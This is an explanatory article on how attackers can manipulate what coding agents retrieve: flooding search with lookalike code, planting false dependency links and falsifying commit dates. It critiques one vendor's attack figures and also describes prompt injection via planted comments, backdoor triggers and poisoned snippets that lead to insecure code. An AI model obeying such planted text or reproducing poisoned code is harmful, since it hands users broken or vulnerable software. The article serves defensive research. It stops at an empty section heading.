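# Retrieval manipulation against coding agents: context stuffing, fake dependencies and falsified commit history

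## How does a coding agent decide what code to read?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write or repair software. Given a bug report or feature request, it reads parts of a code base, edits files and usually runs tests to check the edit. Most real code bases are too big for the model to read whole, so the agent first searches the repository (a project's files and the record of their past changes) and passes a small selection to the model. An agent that looks up code, documents or history before it writes is called a retrieval-augmented code agent.

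Retrieval manipulation changes what a coding agent retrieves, or how its search ranks the results, so that the agent does its task worse. This happens before the model writes any code, and the attacker neither alters the model nor gives it instructions. Three forms appeared together in a 2025 paper on Kodezi Chronos, a debugging system. Context stuffing floods the search with code that resembles the target but does not help with the task. A fake dependency misstates how parts of a program rely on each other. Falsified commit history manipulates the dates of past changes, because some agents prefer recent ones.

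### Why not read everything?

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some windows now hold a million tokens or more, enough for many repositories. But *AOCI* (2026), a proposal for indexing large repositories, observes that models' understanding of whole repositories has not improved as windows have grown. It cites a study of 18 frontier models whose performance fell as the input got longer, an effect known as context rot.

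In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), Maharaj, Menon and colleagues at IBM Research asked a range of models the same 114 questions about four large Java projects, varying the amount of surrounding code from 32,000 tokens to about a million. With multiple-choice answers, Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 89.5% correct at 32,000 tokens to 65.8% at 128,000, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped only from 84.2% at 32,000 to 80.7% at a million. So length alone does not severely harm every model. Irrelevant material seems to do more damage, since in a separate test with planted code fragments the models often failed even when the right evidence was in the context. *RepoReasoner* (2026) also found mixed effects, over a smaller range of lengths. Increasing the retrieved code from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens raised one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for predicting a program's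 output from 36.0% to 40.3%, but lowered the score of its code-specialised version from 40.4% to 37.8%.

These models are no longer the newest, and their successors may cope better. Cost is the more lasting reason to be selective, because every token the agent reads costs money and very little of a repository matters to any one task. In *ContextBench* (2026), a test of retrieval on 1,136 real repair tasks, expert developers marked the code that each repair required, which came to about four files and 460 lines per task. The repository snapshots in a similar test, *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), average about 1,270 files each.

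### From bug report to patch

Django is a widely used Python web framework. When a developer changes the structure of an application's data, Django generates a small program, called a migration, that changes the database to match. In 2021, Vens reported in *Missing import statement in generated migration* that some migrations crashed because they used the name `models` without importing it. An agent working on this bug report goes through roughly five steps.

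1. **Query.** The agent turns the report into something it can search with, such as the keywords "migration" and "import", or the full text of the report.
2. **Candidate chunks.** An indexer has already cut the repository into chunks, pieces of code or text that the system stores and retrieves as units. A chunk is often one function.
3. **Ranking.** The retriever, the search component, scores every chunk against the query and keeps the *k* best. This is top-k retrieval. If *k* is 10, the chunk in eleventh place might as well not exist.
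4. **Context.** The agent places the surviving chunks next to the bug report in the model's input.
5. **Patch.** The model writes a change to the code, and the agent may run tests on it.

Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a survey of 152 papers, express the basic process in two formulas, slightly simplified here as C = R(q) and y = G(q, C), where q is the query, R the retriever, C the retrieved context, G the language model and y the code it writes. The repository does not appear in the second formula, so the model learns about this particular project only through C while it works. Most current agents repeat the process several times, using what they read in one round to shape the next query, but they still have to choose what to read in each round.

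Django's mailing-list copy of *Missing import statement in generated migration* (2021) includes a proposed one-line fix for the defect, in `serializer.py`. A class in that file converts Python types into text, and its list of required imports was empty for one type. But nothing in the report's title suggests a serializer, and the word "models" appears throughout a web framework.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, use this bug to show how a search goes wrong even without an attacker. LocAgent, at the time a leading agent for finding the code to change, found some sensible starting points but stopped before it reached the source of the error and named the wrong places. Qin and Xie logged agents on 287 tasks, and in 27% to 35% of those tasks the agents opened none of the files they needed. Because agents already fail fairly often without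 an attack, any measurement of an attack has to subtract those ordinary failures.

### Three signals an attacker can move

The most common signal is textual similarity. The older method counts words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a chunk higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. The newer method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever treats each list as an arrow and ranks a chunk higher the smaller the angle between its arrow and the query's. According to Stribling (2026), in *Securely indexing large codebases*, the code editor Cursor splits each changed file into chunks along the code's syntax and converts them into embeddings for later search.

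Embeddings blur distinctions that matter in code. When Wang and colleagues searched Django's history, word matching with a tokenizer that recognised code names led the agent to all the right files for 79.7% of bugs, compared with 73.6% for a strong embedding model. They suspect that names like `MigrationWriter` and `OperationWriter` are close in meaning while the code behind them does different jobs. Both methods use similarity to the query as a proxy for usefulness, but Qin and Xie stress that the file an agent needs next often doesn't resemble the query. For example, an error message may name a test when the cause is in another module. Anyone who can write text can also make it similar to a query.

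A coding agent can also find code through a code graph, a network whose nodes are files, functions or commits (recorded changes) and whose edges are relations such as "imports" or "calls". According to Tao and colleagues, the retriever usually finds a few starting nodes by text matching, then follows their edges to collect neighbouring nodes. This brings in a file that shares no words with the bug report, as long as something relevant calls it. A false edge brings in an irrelevant file the same way, even if the file's text doesn't resemble the query.

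Version history is the remaining source. Each commit records what changed, who changed it, the date and a short explanatory message. *HAFixAgent* (2025) retrieves the commit that last touched the faulty lines, on the assumption that it may reveal the cause. Wang and colleagues gave LocAgent a searchable record of the 7,000 commits before each bug, along with summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. For the Django bug, a plain search of commit messages for "migration" and "import" finds earlier fixes to the same subsystem. Across the whole test set, the agent's top five files included every file that needed changing for 76.5% of bugs, up from 71.6% without the history. In projects with short histories, the share fell from 67.4% to 54.3%, though that group held only 46 bugs. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the search distracted the agent by returning commits of little relevance.

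Besides commits, agents draw on pull requests (proposed changes), code reviews and issue discussions, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). Some systems also apply recency weighting, which ranks newer code or commits above older ones. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a well-organised history improves repairs for several models, and recommends also training agents on misleading history so that they learn when to rely on history.

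### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a search went. Precision is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant chunks that the search retrieved.

Suppose a repair needs four chunks of code, and the retriever returns ten (*k* = 10), including three of the four. Precision is 3/10, or 0.3, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Doubling *k* to 20 might catch the missing chunk, which would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 4/20, or 0.2. Suppose instead that *k* stays at 10 and somebody adds lookalike code that pushes two of the three useful chunks off the list. Precision drops to 0.1 and recall to 0.25, even though the model, the bug and the four useful chunks haven't changed.

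Real agents tend to favour recall over precision. In *ContextBench*, GPT-5 with a simple set of search tools read 61% of the lines that the experts had marked, but only 30% of the lines it read were marked. Some of the other 70% may have helped a little, since the annotators kept their selections as compact as they could. Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision (53%) but lower recall (31%), and solved fewer tasks (36% against 47%). *ContextBench* takes the pattern across its four models as a sign that recall predicts success, although four models are too few to separate the effect of good retrieval from that of general ability.

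There is also evidence that retrieval quality and task success are only loosely linked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, describes a retrieval tool that raised precision over the first ten results from 0.095 to 0.313 and recall from 0.120 to 0.272, without a matching gain in finished tasks. Similarly, an attack that ruins the ranking may not make the agent fail, because the model may ignore the bad results or search again. A study that measures only the ranking can't show whether the agent would fail.

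### Who can write to the sources?

The attacker's options depend on where they stand.

| Position | What this person can change | Signals within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Issues and comments at once; code and commit messages after a maintainer accepts them | Text similarity, then links and history |
| Package author | The package's code, its declared dependencies and its own history | Text similarity and links, if the agent indexes installed packages |
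| Holder of a compromised maintainer account | Anything the maintainer may push | All three |
| Someone with access to the index | Stored chunks, embeddings and graph edges, while the source code stays intact | All three |

An outside contributor is in a better position than the table suggests, because bug reports on a public project are public. An attacker can read the likely query before the agent runs, or write it by filing the report. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests attackers with and without knowledge of the query. In the first scenario, the attacker learns what developers will ask from public requirements or code review discussions, and plants code to match. In the second, the attacker has to guess, and plants code for a range of common programming tasks. The attacker doesn't know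 which retriever the victim uses in either scenario.

Attackers less often have access to the index, but tampering with it is harder to notice because a reviewer will find nothing wrong in the source code. When an index is shared, more people's files can affect what the agent retrieves. Stribling explains that Cursor lets a new team member start from a colleague's index, since copies of a code base within one organisation are on average 92% similar. The server drops any search result for a file that the new member's machine cannot prove it holds. This stops code from leaking between users and would also remove a file that exists only in the colleague's copy. It does not remove a lookalike file in the shared repository, because every member then holds that file.

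### Prompt injection and training-data poisoning

The kind of prompt injection that concerns coding agents hides instructions in text that the agent will retrieve. For example, an attacker might write a comment in a source file telling any AI assistant that reads it to remove a password check. The attack works only if the model obeys. Context stuffing contains no instructions, so it would work just as well on a model that never followed instructions in retrieved text.

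Training-data poisoning happens earlier than retrieval manipulation, before the model is trained. An attacker might publish hundreds of repositories that all use the same unsafe way of storing passwords, hoping that a language model developer will train on them. If the attack succeeds, the model's weights encode the unsafe method, which can then appear in code the model writes for any project. Retrieval manipulation doesn't change the weights, so it can be removed by cleaning the repository and its index.

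False text that contains no instructions is hard to classify as either retrieval manipulation or prompt injection. For example, an attacker might plant a comment saying that a certain file is the only place where Django collects imports for migrations. The comment's keywords raise the chunk's ranking, which is retrieval manipulation. Once the model reads the comment, the false claim may send the agent to the wrong file, an effect that resembles prompt injection. A defence that scans retrieved text for instructions would miss the comment.

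### What goes wrong for the victim

The most obvious harm is a failed task, where the agent gives up or returns a patch that does not fix the bug. Tests usually expose this failure.

An agent can also follow false leads and still reach the right patch, so a test suite won't reveal the wasted retrieval. LocAgent's tool for fetching code returns an average of about 7,100 tokens per call, so each false lead costs money. When Wang and colleagues added history search to an agent, the average cost of bugs it failed to solve with or without the search rose from $0.59 to $0.87. That increase came from a useful feature, not an attack, but it gives an idea of what fruitless retrieval costs.

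The third harm is insecure code, where the patch does what the user asked but contains a vulnerability. This typically happens because the model imitated a poisoned snippet, a planted chunk whose content is itself harmful. Lin and colleagues give the example of `gets`, a C function that reads input without limiting its length. If the retrieved code calls `gets`, the generated code may call it too. In their worst case, where the attacker knew the query, a single poisoned example left about 48% of the generated code vulnerable. Ordinary tests can miss such vulnerabilities because they check whether the program does its job.

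Studies of these attacks tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. That goal may be any of the three harms, so a 48% success rate could refer to vulnerable code in one study and failed repairs in another.

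## Where do the three attacks come from, and what was measured?

All three attacks come from a short passage in a 2025 paper by Kodezi, a company that sells software-maintenance tools. The paper introduced Kodezi's debugging model, Chronos. Chronos's retriever starts near the error in the code graph and follows edges until a confidence score passes a threshold. Kodezi's *Introducing Chronos-1, LLM for debugging code* describes an index that combines embeddings, dependency graphs and commit history, so each attack targets one of the signals Chronos relies on.

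Kodezi's researchers tried nine attacks on Chronos and sorted them into three categories. They gave each attack a single line of description.

| Category | Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval manipulation | Context stuffing | Floods retrieval with similar but irrelevant code | 31.4% | Relevance filtering |
| Retrieval manipulation | Dependency confusion | Creates fake dependencies to mislead the graph search | 27.8% | Graph validation |
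| Retrieval manipulation | Temporal attack | Manipulates commit timestamps | 11.2% | Timestamp verification |
| Input perturbation | Code obfuscation | Makes names and control flow confusing | 23.1% | Normalising the code's syntax tree |
| Input perturbation | Prompt injection | Puts malicious instructions in the bug description | 12.3% | Input sanitisation |
| Input perturbation | Misleading comments | Adds comments that contradict the code | 8.7% | Checking comments against code |
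| Data poisoning | Gradient attack | Crafts examples that maximise the model's error | 19.3% | Gradient clipping |
| Data poisoning | Label flipping | Supplies training examples with wrong fixes | 15.6% | Consistency checks |
| Data poisoning | Backdoor trigger | Uses code patterns that set off incorrect fixes | 5.2% | Anomaly detection |

The name "dependency confusion" is unfortunate because security researchers already use it for a different attack on package managers, in which a build installs an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name. Kodezi's line describes a false link in the code graph.

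Of the nine attacks, context stuffing has the highest success rate and fake dependencies the second highest. The three retrieval manipulation attacks succeed 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 14.7% for input perturbation and 13.4% for data poisoning. Context stuffing also succeeded about two and a half times as often as prompt injection, which gets far more attention. If those figures are sound, a team that only scans retrieved text for hidden instructions is guarding against the less successful of these two attacks.

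### The "natural defense"

Below the table, the researchers write that the graph structure "provides natural defense against context stuffing" and cite a detection rate of 68.6%, which is the lowest of the nine.

The claim could still be true in a relative sense. A search that ranks chunks by text similarity alone might do even worse against a flood of lookalikes, because it has no other way to tell them apart. A graph search could also use the edges between pieces of code, and a planted function that nothing calls has few edges leading to it. Kodezi's ordinary benchmark, Multi Random Retrieval, gives this some support. It consists of 5,000 debugging scenarios with clues scattered over 10 to 50 files, and by design 70% of the retrievable material is plausible but irrelevant. Kodezi reports that 89.2% of Chronos's first ten results were relevant, against 55.2% for GPT-4.1 with conventional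 retrieval.

But nobody placed those distractors to beat the graph. The direct test would be to run the same stuffing samples with both graph search and plain similarity search. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so 68.6% could be a big improvement on similarity search or no improvement at all.

The researchers' explanation for the weak temporal attack has the same gap. They attribute the attack's weakness to "multi-signal validation", meaning that Chronos checks dates against other evidence. But dates may simply matter little to Chronos, even though one of its scoring formulas gives recency a weight of 30%. When the researchers removed time-based weights from the graph search, debugging success fell only from 87.1% to 82.3%. Removing the edges that represent code structure cut it to 71.2%. An attacker who made the dates useless would therefore gain less than one who made the structural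 edges useless, which fits the order of the two attacks in the table. This is only a rough guide, because a false date can do more harm than a missing one.

### What counted as a success?

The paper doesn't define success. In context stuffing, success could mean that a planted chunk appeared among the results, that it pushed out a useful one, or that Chronos failed to fix the bug. The first is much easier to achieve than the last. For prompt injection, success presumably means that the model followed the planted instruction. So the nine rates may measure different things, and the ranking of attacks could partly reflect how strict each definition was.

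If an attack counted as successful whenever the repair failed, its success rate needs to be compared with how often repairs fail without an attack. The paper gives conflicting figures for this. Its abstract puts Chronos's success rate at 67.3%, which leaves 32.7% of bugs unfixed. Context stuffing's 31.4% success rate would then mean that Chronos failed slightly less often under attack. Elsewhere the paper gives an overall success rate of 87.1%, which leaves 12.9% unfixed, so stuffing would add 18.5 percentage points of failures. If the researchers attacked only bugs that Chronos normally fixes, the attack would account for all 31.4 points. The published figure is therefore compatible with anything from no harm to serious harm.

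Some of those ordinary failures look just like the result of an attack. The researchers sorted 2,500 failed sessions by cause, and in 312 of them (12.5%) Chronos had retrieved the wrong context because it confused things with similar meanings. If about a third of all bugs go unfixed, roughly 4% of all bugs would go unfixed because of this accidental confusion.

Del Orbe (2026) includes the kind of baseline that is missing here, a measurement without an attack. The study used comments, documentation and variable names to push code generators towards insecure code, in 2,800 trials on four older models, including GPT-4. The models produced vulnerable code in 3.5% of cases without an attack and 37.4% with one, so a reader can attribute about 34 percentage points to the attack. The attacks included direct instructions, so the result is a poor estimate of the effect of context stuffing.

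The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers built the attacks. It doesn't report how many lookalike chunks they planted, how closely these resembled the target, or whether the attacker had seen the bug report. All three should matter a great deal. Planting ten functions in a repository of a million lines is a different attack from planting ten thousand, but both would fit Kodezi's one-line description. It is also unclear what the data-poisoning rows measure, because the account of the test mentions no poisoned training run.

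### Detection rates that add nothing

Kodezi's table lists a detection rate next to each success rate, and the two add up to exactly 100% in all nine rows. For example, context stuffing succeeds 31.4% of the time and Chronos detects it 68.6% of the time. For fake dependencies, the rates are 27.8% and 72.2%.

An attack can fail without being noticed, for instance because the planted code ranked too low or the model ignored it. An attack can also succeed after a detector raises an alarm, if nothing acts on it. If the two columns were measured independently, neither of these happened even once in thousands of attempts. It is much more likely that the researchers counted every failed attack as detected. The detection rate would then just be 100 minus the success rate, and it would be no evidence that Chronos noticed anything.

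Anyone who wants to copy the mitigations needs to know how many attacks they stopped, which Kodezi's table doesn't show. If 31 of 100 stuffing attempts succeed, a relevance filter may have caught the other 69, or it may have caught 10 while the remaining 59 failed on their own. The table would look the same in both cases, though the filter is nearly useless in the second.

The paper also doesn't report false alarms, meaning the share of good chunks that the filter rejects. A detection rate means little without that figure, because a filter that rejected every chunk would stop all context stuffing but make the agent useless. By one count in the paper, Chronos retrieves an average of 127 graph nodes per bug. A filter that wrongly rejected 5% of legitimate nodes would discard about six per bug, and one of those might contain the cause.

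The paper also doesn't make clear whether the mitigations were switched on during the test. If they were, the 31.4% rate was measured with relevance filtering in place, and the undefended rate could be far higher. If they weren't, the mitigation column only lists suggestions. The word "detection" suggests they were on, but the paper contains no run with a mitigation off and no test of any mitigation alone, so it provides no evidence of how well relevance filtering, graph validation or timestamp verification works.

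### One thousand samples of what?

The table's caption gives the sample size as "1,000 attack samples per category". The table lists three entries under "Category" and nine under "Attack Type", so the caption could mean 1,000 samples for each attack type or 1,000 shared among three attack types.

The difference affects how precise the figures are. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent samples, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.314 and *n* = 1,000, the margin is 2.9 points, giving a range of about 28.5% to 34.3%. With *n* = 333, the margin is 5.0 points, giving a range of 26.4% to 36.4%.

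The reported percentages suggest that each attack had 1,000 samples. If 1,000 samples were split evenly among the three attacks, each would have 333 or 334. Then 37 successes would round to 11.1% and 38 to 11.4%, so no whole number of successes gives the table's 11.2% for temporal attacks. An even split can't produce the rates for backdoor triggers and gradient attacks either, whereas 1,000 samples per attack can produce any percentage with one decimal place. The narrower range is therefore the better guess, unless the researchers split the samples unevenly or averaged several runs.

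Even then, the data don't establish that context stuffing works better than fake dependencies. The gap between them is 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points for 1,000 samples each and about 7 points for 333. The 20.2-point lead over temporal attacks is far too large to be chance with either sample size. These calculations assume the samples are independent. If many came from the same few repositories, the true margins are wider. The researchers say they report all metrics with standard deviations and 95% confidence intervals, but the adversarial table has neither.

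### How far to trust the rest of the paper

A careless table in an otherwise careful paper might deserve the benefit of the doubt. This paper has similar problems throughout.

The clearest inconsistency is in the overall success rate. One table gives 67.3% on the 5,000 scenarios of Multi Random Retrieval, and the conclusion gives 65.3%. Another table gives 87.1% on the same scenarios, with success defined as the share of bugs "correctly fixed and validated". The researchers also estimated the highest score that better retrieval could bring by testing an oracle retriever, a hypothetical search that always returns exactly the right code. It scored 78.9%. If that ceiling is right, the 87.1% must be wrong, because it would mean Chronos's real search outperformed a perfect one.

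Chronos's reported speed varies even more. Its average time per fix is 42.3 minutes in one table, 14.7 minutes in another, 4.2 minutes in a third and 134.7 seconds in a fourth. The average number of attempts is 7.8 in some places and 2.2 in others. Some of these tables may cover different sets of bugs, but the paper doesn't explain the differences. Five bibliography entries have rows of x's in place of part of an identification number, and two of those entries cite benchmarks on which the paper reports results.

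Kodezi's public code repository has the same problem. It lists results for Chronos and other models on SWE-bench Lite, a public set of 300 real repair tasks, including 241 fixes (80.33%) for Chronos and 43 (14.2%) for Claude 4.1 Opus. But 43 out of 300 is 14.3%, and no whole number of tasks out of 300 gives 14.2% or the 13.8% listed for GPT-4.1. Both percentages match the paper's results for these models on Multi Random Retrieval, so Kodezi may have copied them from that benchmark.

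None of this proves that the adversarial figures are wrong, but they come from a preprint in which Kodezi tested its own commercial product. *Research Paper*, a page in Kodezi's documentation, describes the work as "published in peer-reviewed venues", but the only publication it names is the preprint, which is on a server that does not require peer review. The 31.4% is therefore better read as a reason to test context stuffing properly than as an estimate of how often it works.

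### What outsiders can check

Kodezi has revised the paper since it first appeared in July 2025. The abstract of the fourth version, from December 2025, adds the SWE-bench Lite result and comparisons with newer models but doesn't mention the adversarial test. The abstract doesn't show whether that version still has the same table, so anyone who quotes the 31.4% should say which version it came from.

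Kodezi's *License & Proprietary Notice* lists what the company has made public, including the paper, architecture documentation, evaluation results, reference algorithms and a sample of 500 scenarios from Multi Random Retrieval. The model's weights, training data and production software remain private. The code repository also contains Chronos's 300 predicted patches for SWE-bench Lite and logs of the runs, so an outsider can apply the patches and run the tests. These files don't help anyone check the adversarial table, since the repository's overview lists no attack samples.

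Independent researchers could build their own attacks if they had access to Chronos, but its release status is unclear. Kodezi planned a limited beta for the end of 2025 and general availability in the first quarter of 2026. Product Hunt's *Kodezi*, a listing on a product-launch site, gives 4 December 2025 as the launch date of Chronos-1. Yet in February 2026, Kodezi's *Chronos-1* still described the model as "not publicly released or available yet". In May 2026, Kodezi's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* answered "Not yet" to whether the public could use it, and promised a release in the first quarter of 2026, which had already ended. Kodezi's *Multi Random Retrieval Benchmark* gave the same expired date for the full set of 5,000 scenarios. The company may simply not have updated its help pages. Product Hunt also lists a Kodezi product launched on 5 May 2026, described as an "AI CTO for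 codebases", but the listing doesn't show whether Chronos is part of it.

No one seems to have independently reproduced the adversarial results. Without the attack samples or a definition of success, even a researcher with full access to Chronos could only run a new experiment, and a different success rate would not show whether Kodezi's was wrong.

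## How does a flood of similar code make an agent fail?

Context stuffing can hurt an agent in two ways. In displacement, the planted code pushes useful code off the list of search results, so the model never sees it. In distraction, the useful code stays on the list, but the planted code around it leads the model to use it badly. Kodezi's 31.4% success rate for context stuffing doesn't separate the two. Reading more search results defends against displacement but exposes the model to more distractors.

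### Displacement

Suppose a repository contains eight chunks that matter for a repair, and the agent reads the top ten search results. Normally six of the eight are among them, so precision is 60% (6/10) and recall is 75% (6/8). An attacker then adds twenty chunks that match the bug report so well that only three chunks, all useful, still rank above them. Planted chunks take the other seven places, so precision falls to 30% (3/10) and recall to 37.5% (3/8).

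Thirteen of the planted chunks never reach the model when the agent reads ten results, but they limit what it gains by reading more. If it reads twenty, it gets the same three useful chunks and seventeen planted ones. It recovers all six useful chunks only when it reads thirty, since twenty planted chunks can push any other chunk down by at most twenty places. In general, an agent that normally reads *k* results has to read *k* + *m* to be sure of recovering everything that *m* planted chunks pushed out.

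Repeated code can also crowd out needed code by accident. *VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 16,490 code completion tasks from RepoBench, a benchmark that labels which code from other files each task needs. A retriever may return a function's signature, its body and a line that calls it as three separate results. As a result, the top five results covered fewer than three distinct pieces of code on average, and they included the needed code in only 46.6% of tasks. Limiting each function or class to one result raised that share by about 17 percentage points, to about 64%.

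Removing exact duplicates made almost no difference (46.5%), because the repeated results described the same function in different text. An attacker's lookalikes would differ in text too. If they also had different names and were in separate files, the one-place rule would treat them as separate functions and keep them all.

Length limits can also cut useful code after the search has found it. Lu and colleagues limited the model's input to 4,096 tokens and each result to 1,024. Even with the better-organised list, the input included the complete snippet in only 39.6% of tasks. Under such limits, four long planted chunks at the top of the list could fill the whole input.

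The damage depends on whether the model can manage without the missing code. *RepoShapley* (2026), a method for choosing context, is based on the observation that some snippets help only in combination with others. Losing one snippet can therefore make another useless even if it is retrieved, and the damage is then greater than the drop in recall suggests.

*Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) gives a rough idea of how poor retrieval affects the finished code. With five retrieved snippets per task, the same trained model reproduced the original Java code exactly in 15.3% of 2,139 cases with a weaker retriever and 26.8% with a better one. The paper compared retrievers rather than testing an attack, and the model could not search again, whereas an agent that notices a missing function can look it up by name.

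### Distraction

Measuring distraction requires keeping the useful code in the context and changing only what surrounds it. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, did this with outdated code. They found 17 functions whose arguments had recently changed, from five Python projects, and asked two models to complete code that calls them. The models saw the current version, the version from just before the change, both or neither. Nothing in the prompt indicated which version was current.

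| Version shown | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used the old call | GPT-4.1 mini used the old call |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

The "neither" row shows the effect of displacement alone. Each model wrote the correct call only once, for a common function in the Requests library that it had probably memorised in training. When they could see the current version, the models were right 17 and 15 times. Displacement should therefore do the most harm when the code is specific to one project, because the model can't know that code from elsewhere.

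The "both" row isolates distraction, because the models had the right code in the context and still followed the old version four or five times out of 17. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases. For 4 out of 17, the 95% range is about 10% to 47%. Both models are also small by current standards.

A successful flood would most resemble the "old only" row, where the useful chunk is gone and a lookalike is in its place. In that case, the models wrote plausible calls with the wrong arguments, usually leaving out a new one. In earlier trials, Weng and colleagues found that strong models ignored misleading snippets if the task specified the required version, so a precise bug report may offer some protection.

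### How similar does a distractor have to be?

Code unrelated to the task seems to do little harm. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, gave agents about 14,000 tokens of code before they started on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs. Relevant code cut the number of read and search commands by 6.6 per run, or 32%. Random code of the same length added only 0.7 commands per run, so the agents didn't spend much effort following it up.

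Maharaj and colleagues describe models as brittle when irrelevant code is present, but their detailed results are milder. They planted a fragment unrelated to the correct answer at the start, middle or end of the context. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-405B answered between 76.3% and 78.1% of multiple-choice Java questions correctly, compared with 76.3% without the fragment. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) found similar resilience after adding distracting constraints to programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.5%, half a percentage point higher than on the original problems. That experiment changed the wording of the task rather than the retrieved code.

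Near-copies are more dangerous. In *Across Programming Language Silos*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced small errors, such as reversed comparisons, into a collection of worked solutions and gave models the three best matches. The models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, did significantly worse when the damaged code was in the language they had to write. The effect was smaller when it was in another language, perhaps because a model can't copy a Java solution directly into a Python program. This is a harsher test than plain context stuffing, because the snippets were wrong rather than irrelevant. *RepoShapley* also attributes harm from relevant-looking snippets to conflicting implementations.

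Planted code that resembles the right code therefore helps an attacker in two ways that random functions would not. It ranks higher in retrieval, and it gives the model a believable alternative.

### Why doesn't a bigger context window solve the problem?

In the earlier example, a larger window lets the agent read thirty results instead of ten, which is enough to include all six useful chunks. But the model also reads all twenty planted chunks, and precision falls to 6/30, or 20%. The planted chunks no longer displace the useful ones, but they may distract the model, and the input is three times as long.

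Earlier research on long inputs found that models often overlooked information in the middle. Maharaj and colleagues found that many newer models instead did better the closer the needed code was to the end. The effect was especially strong for Granite-4-8B, a small IBM model. On open-ended questions about COBOL, an old business language, with 64,000 tokens of context, it scored 15.6% with the needed code at the start, 35.6% in the middle and 62.2% at the end. Llama-3.1-405B's scores varied less, from 73.7% to 83.3%, on multiple-choice Java questions with 128,000 tokens of context. Planted chunks could therefore harm results by pushing useful code into a worse position. Weng and colleagues found no overall effect of order, but their models had only two short snippets to read.

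Long inputs can hurt a model's performance even without distractors. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put a function's description at the start of the input, the instruction to write it at the end, and up to 30,000 blank tokens in between. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o fell from 68.3% to 65.2% and Gemini 2.0 from 86.0% to 84.2%. Gemini did worse at 7,500 tokens, losing 11 points.

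The small open model Llama-3.1-8B was far more fragile, losing about 19 points with 30,000 blanks. In another version of the test, the researchers prevented the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between description and instruction changed. Its score then fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. Du and colleagues link the drop to position biases that models acquire in training. Filtering out chunks before they enter the input avoids this problem, but teaching a model to ignore them does not.

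Newer models do better, at least over moderate lengths. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested two of them on 1,055 competitive programming tasks. With a long input, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 87% to 85% and gpt-oss-120b's from 89% to 88%. They also used 24% and 33% fewer reasoning tokens, respectively. That saves money on these tasks, but it could be a problem on harder ones, where an agent needs to work out which of several similar functions matters.

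The evidence is less consistent for longer contexts. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a proposal for organising AI-written software, cites a strong model whose score on a software-engineering benchmark fell from 29% to 3% as the context grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on Maharaj and colleagues' Java questions barely declined, even at a million tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because writing a working patch is harder than choosing an answer from a list.

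*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested this more directly, on real repairs. It told the model exactly where to make the change and varied how much other code the model saw. On 70 tasks that involved several files, including an outline of the rest of each file led to no more fixes than deleting the rest altogether. Compressed context matched whole files while using 19,000 context tokens per fixed bug instead of 94,000. The extra code in whole files therefore used more tokens without noticeably reducing the number of fixes.

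*Skip the Compressor* (2026) disagrees about trimming, finding that agents fix more issues when they pick whole files. The results may differ because Sam-Bodden's model already had the right location, while an agent without that help has to guess what it can safely leave out. Neither result suggests that surrounding code from the right file distracts current models much, although nobody wrote that code to mislead them.

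On this evidence, a flood of irrelevant code probably harms a strong recent model more by displacing relevant code than by distracting the model. Weaker models are more vulnerable to both, and Tao and colleagues also specifically identify them as prone to context overload. Distraction becomes a serious threat to any model when the planted code offers a plausible competing answer.

### Lookalikes without an attacker

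Ordinary repositories already contain distractors. When a developer copies a function and changes three lines, both versions match the same searches. Tests repeat the names in the code they test. Some projects also keep a complete copy of another project's library among their own files.

Generated files are another source of similar code. In a Django project, the migrations from the earlier example accumulate over the years, and nearly all of them contain the words "migrations", "models" and "import". A search based on the bug report about the missing import could return dozens of these files, none of which contains the defect.

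Old versions cause trouble when an index lags behind the repository, or when a team keeps an outdated interface for existing customers. The 17 misleading functions in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* came from routine edits to popular libraries such as Flask and Requests. The researchers supplied the old versions deliberately, so their results don't show how often a real search would return one.

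This clutter makes an attack easier. In the top-10 example, four of the ten results were irrelevant before the attack, so the attacker had to displace only three useful chunks to halve recall. Clutter also makes an attack harder to recognise, because a planted near-copy looks much like the result of hurried programming. One way around this is to judge each chunk by its effect on the result, regardless of its origin. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025) takes this approach, labelling each retrieved chunk by whether it helps the model complete the code.

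### Can one document stop an answer?

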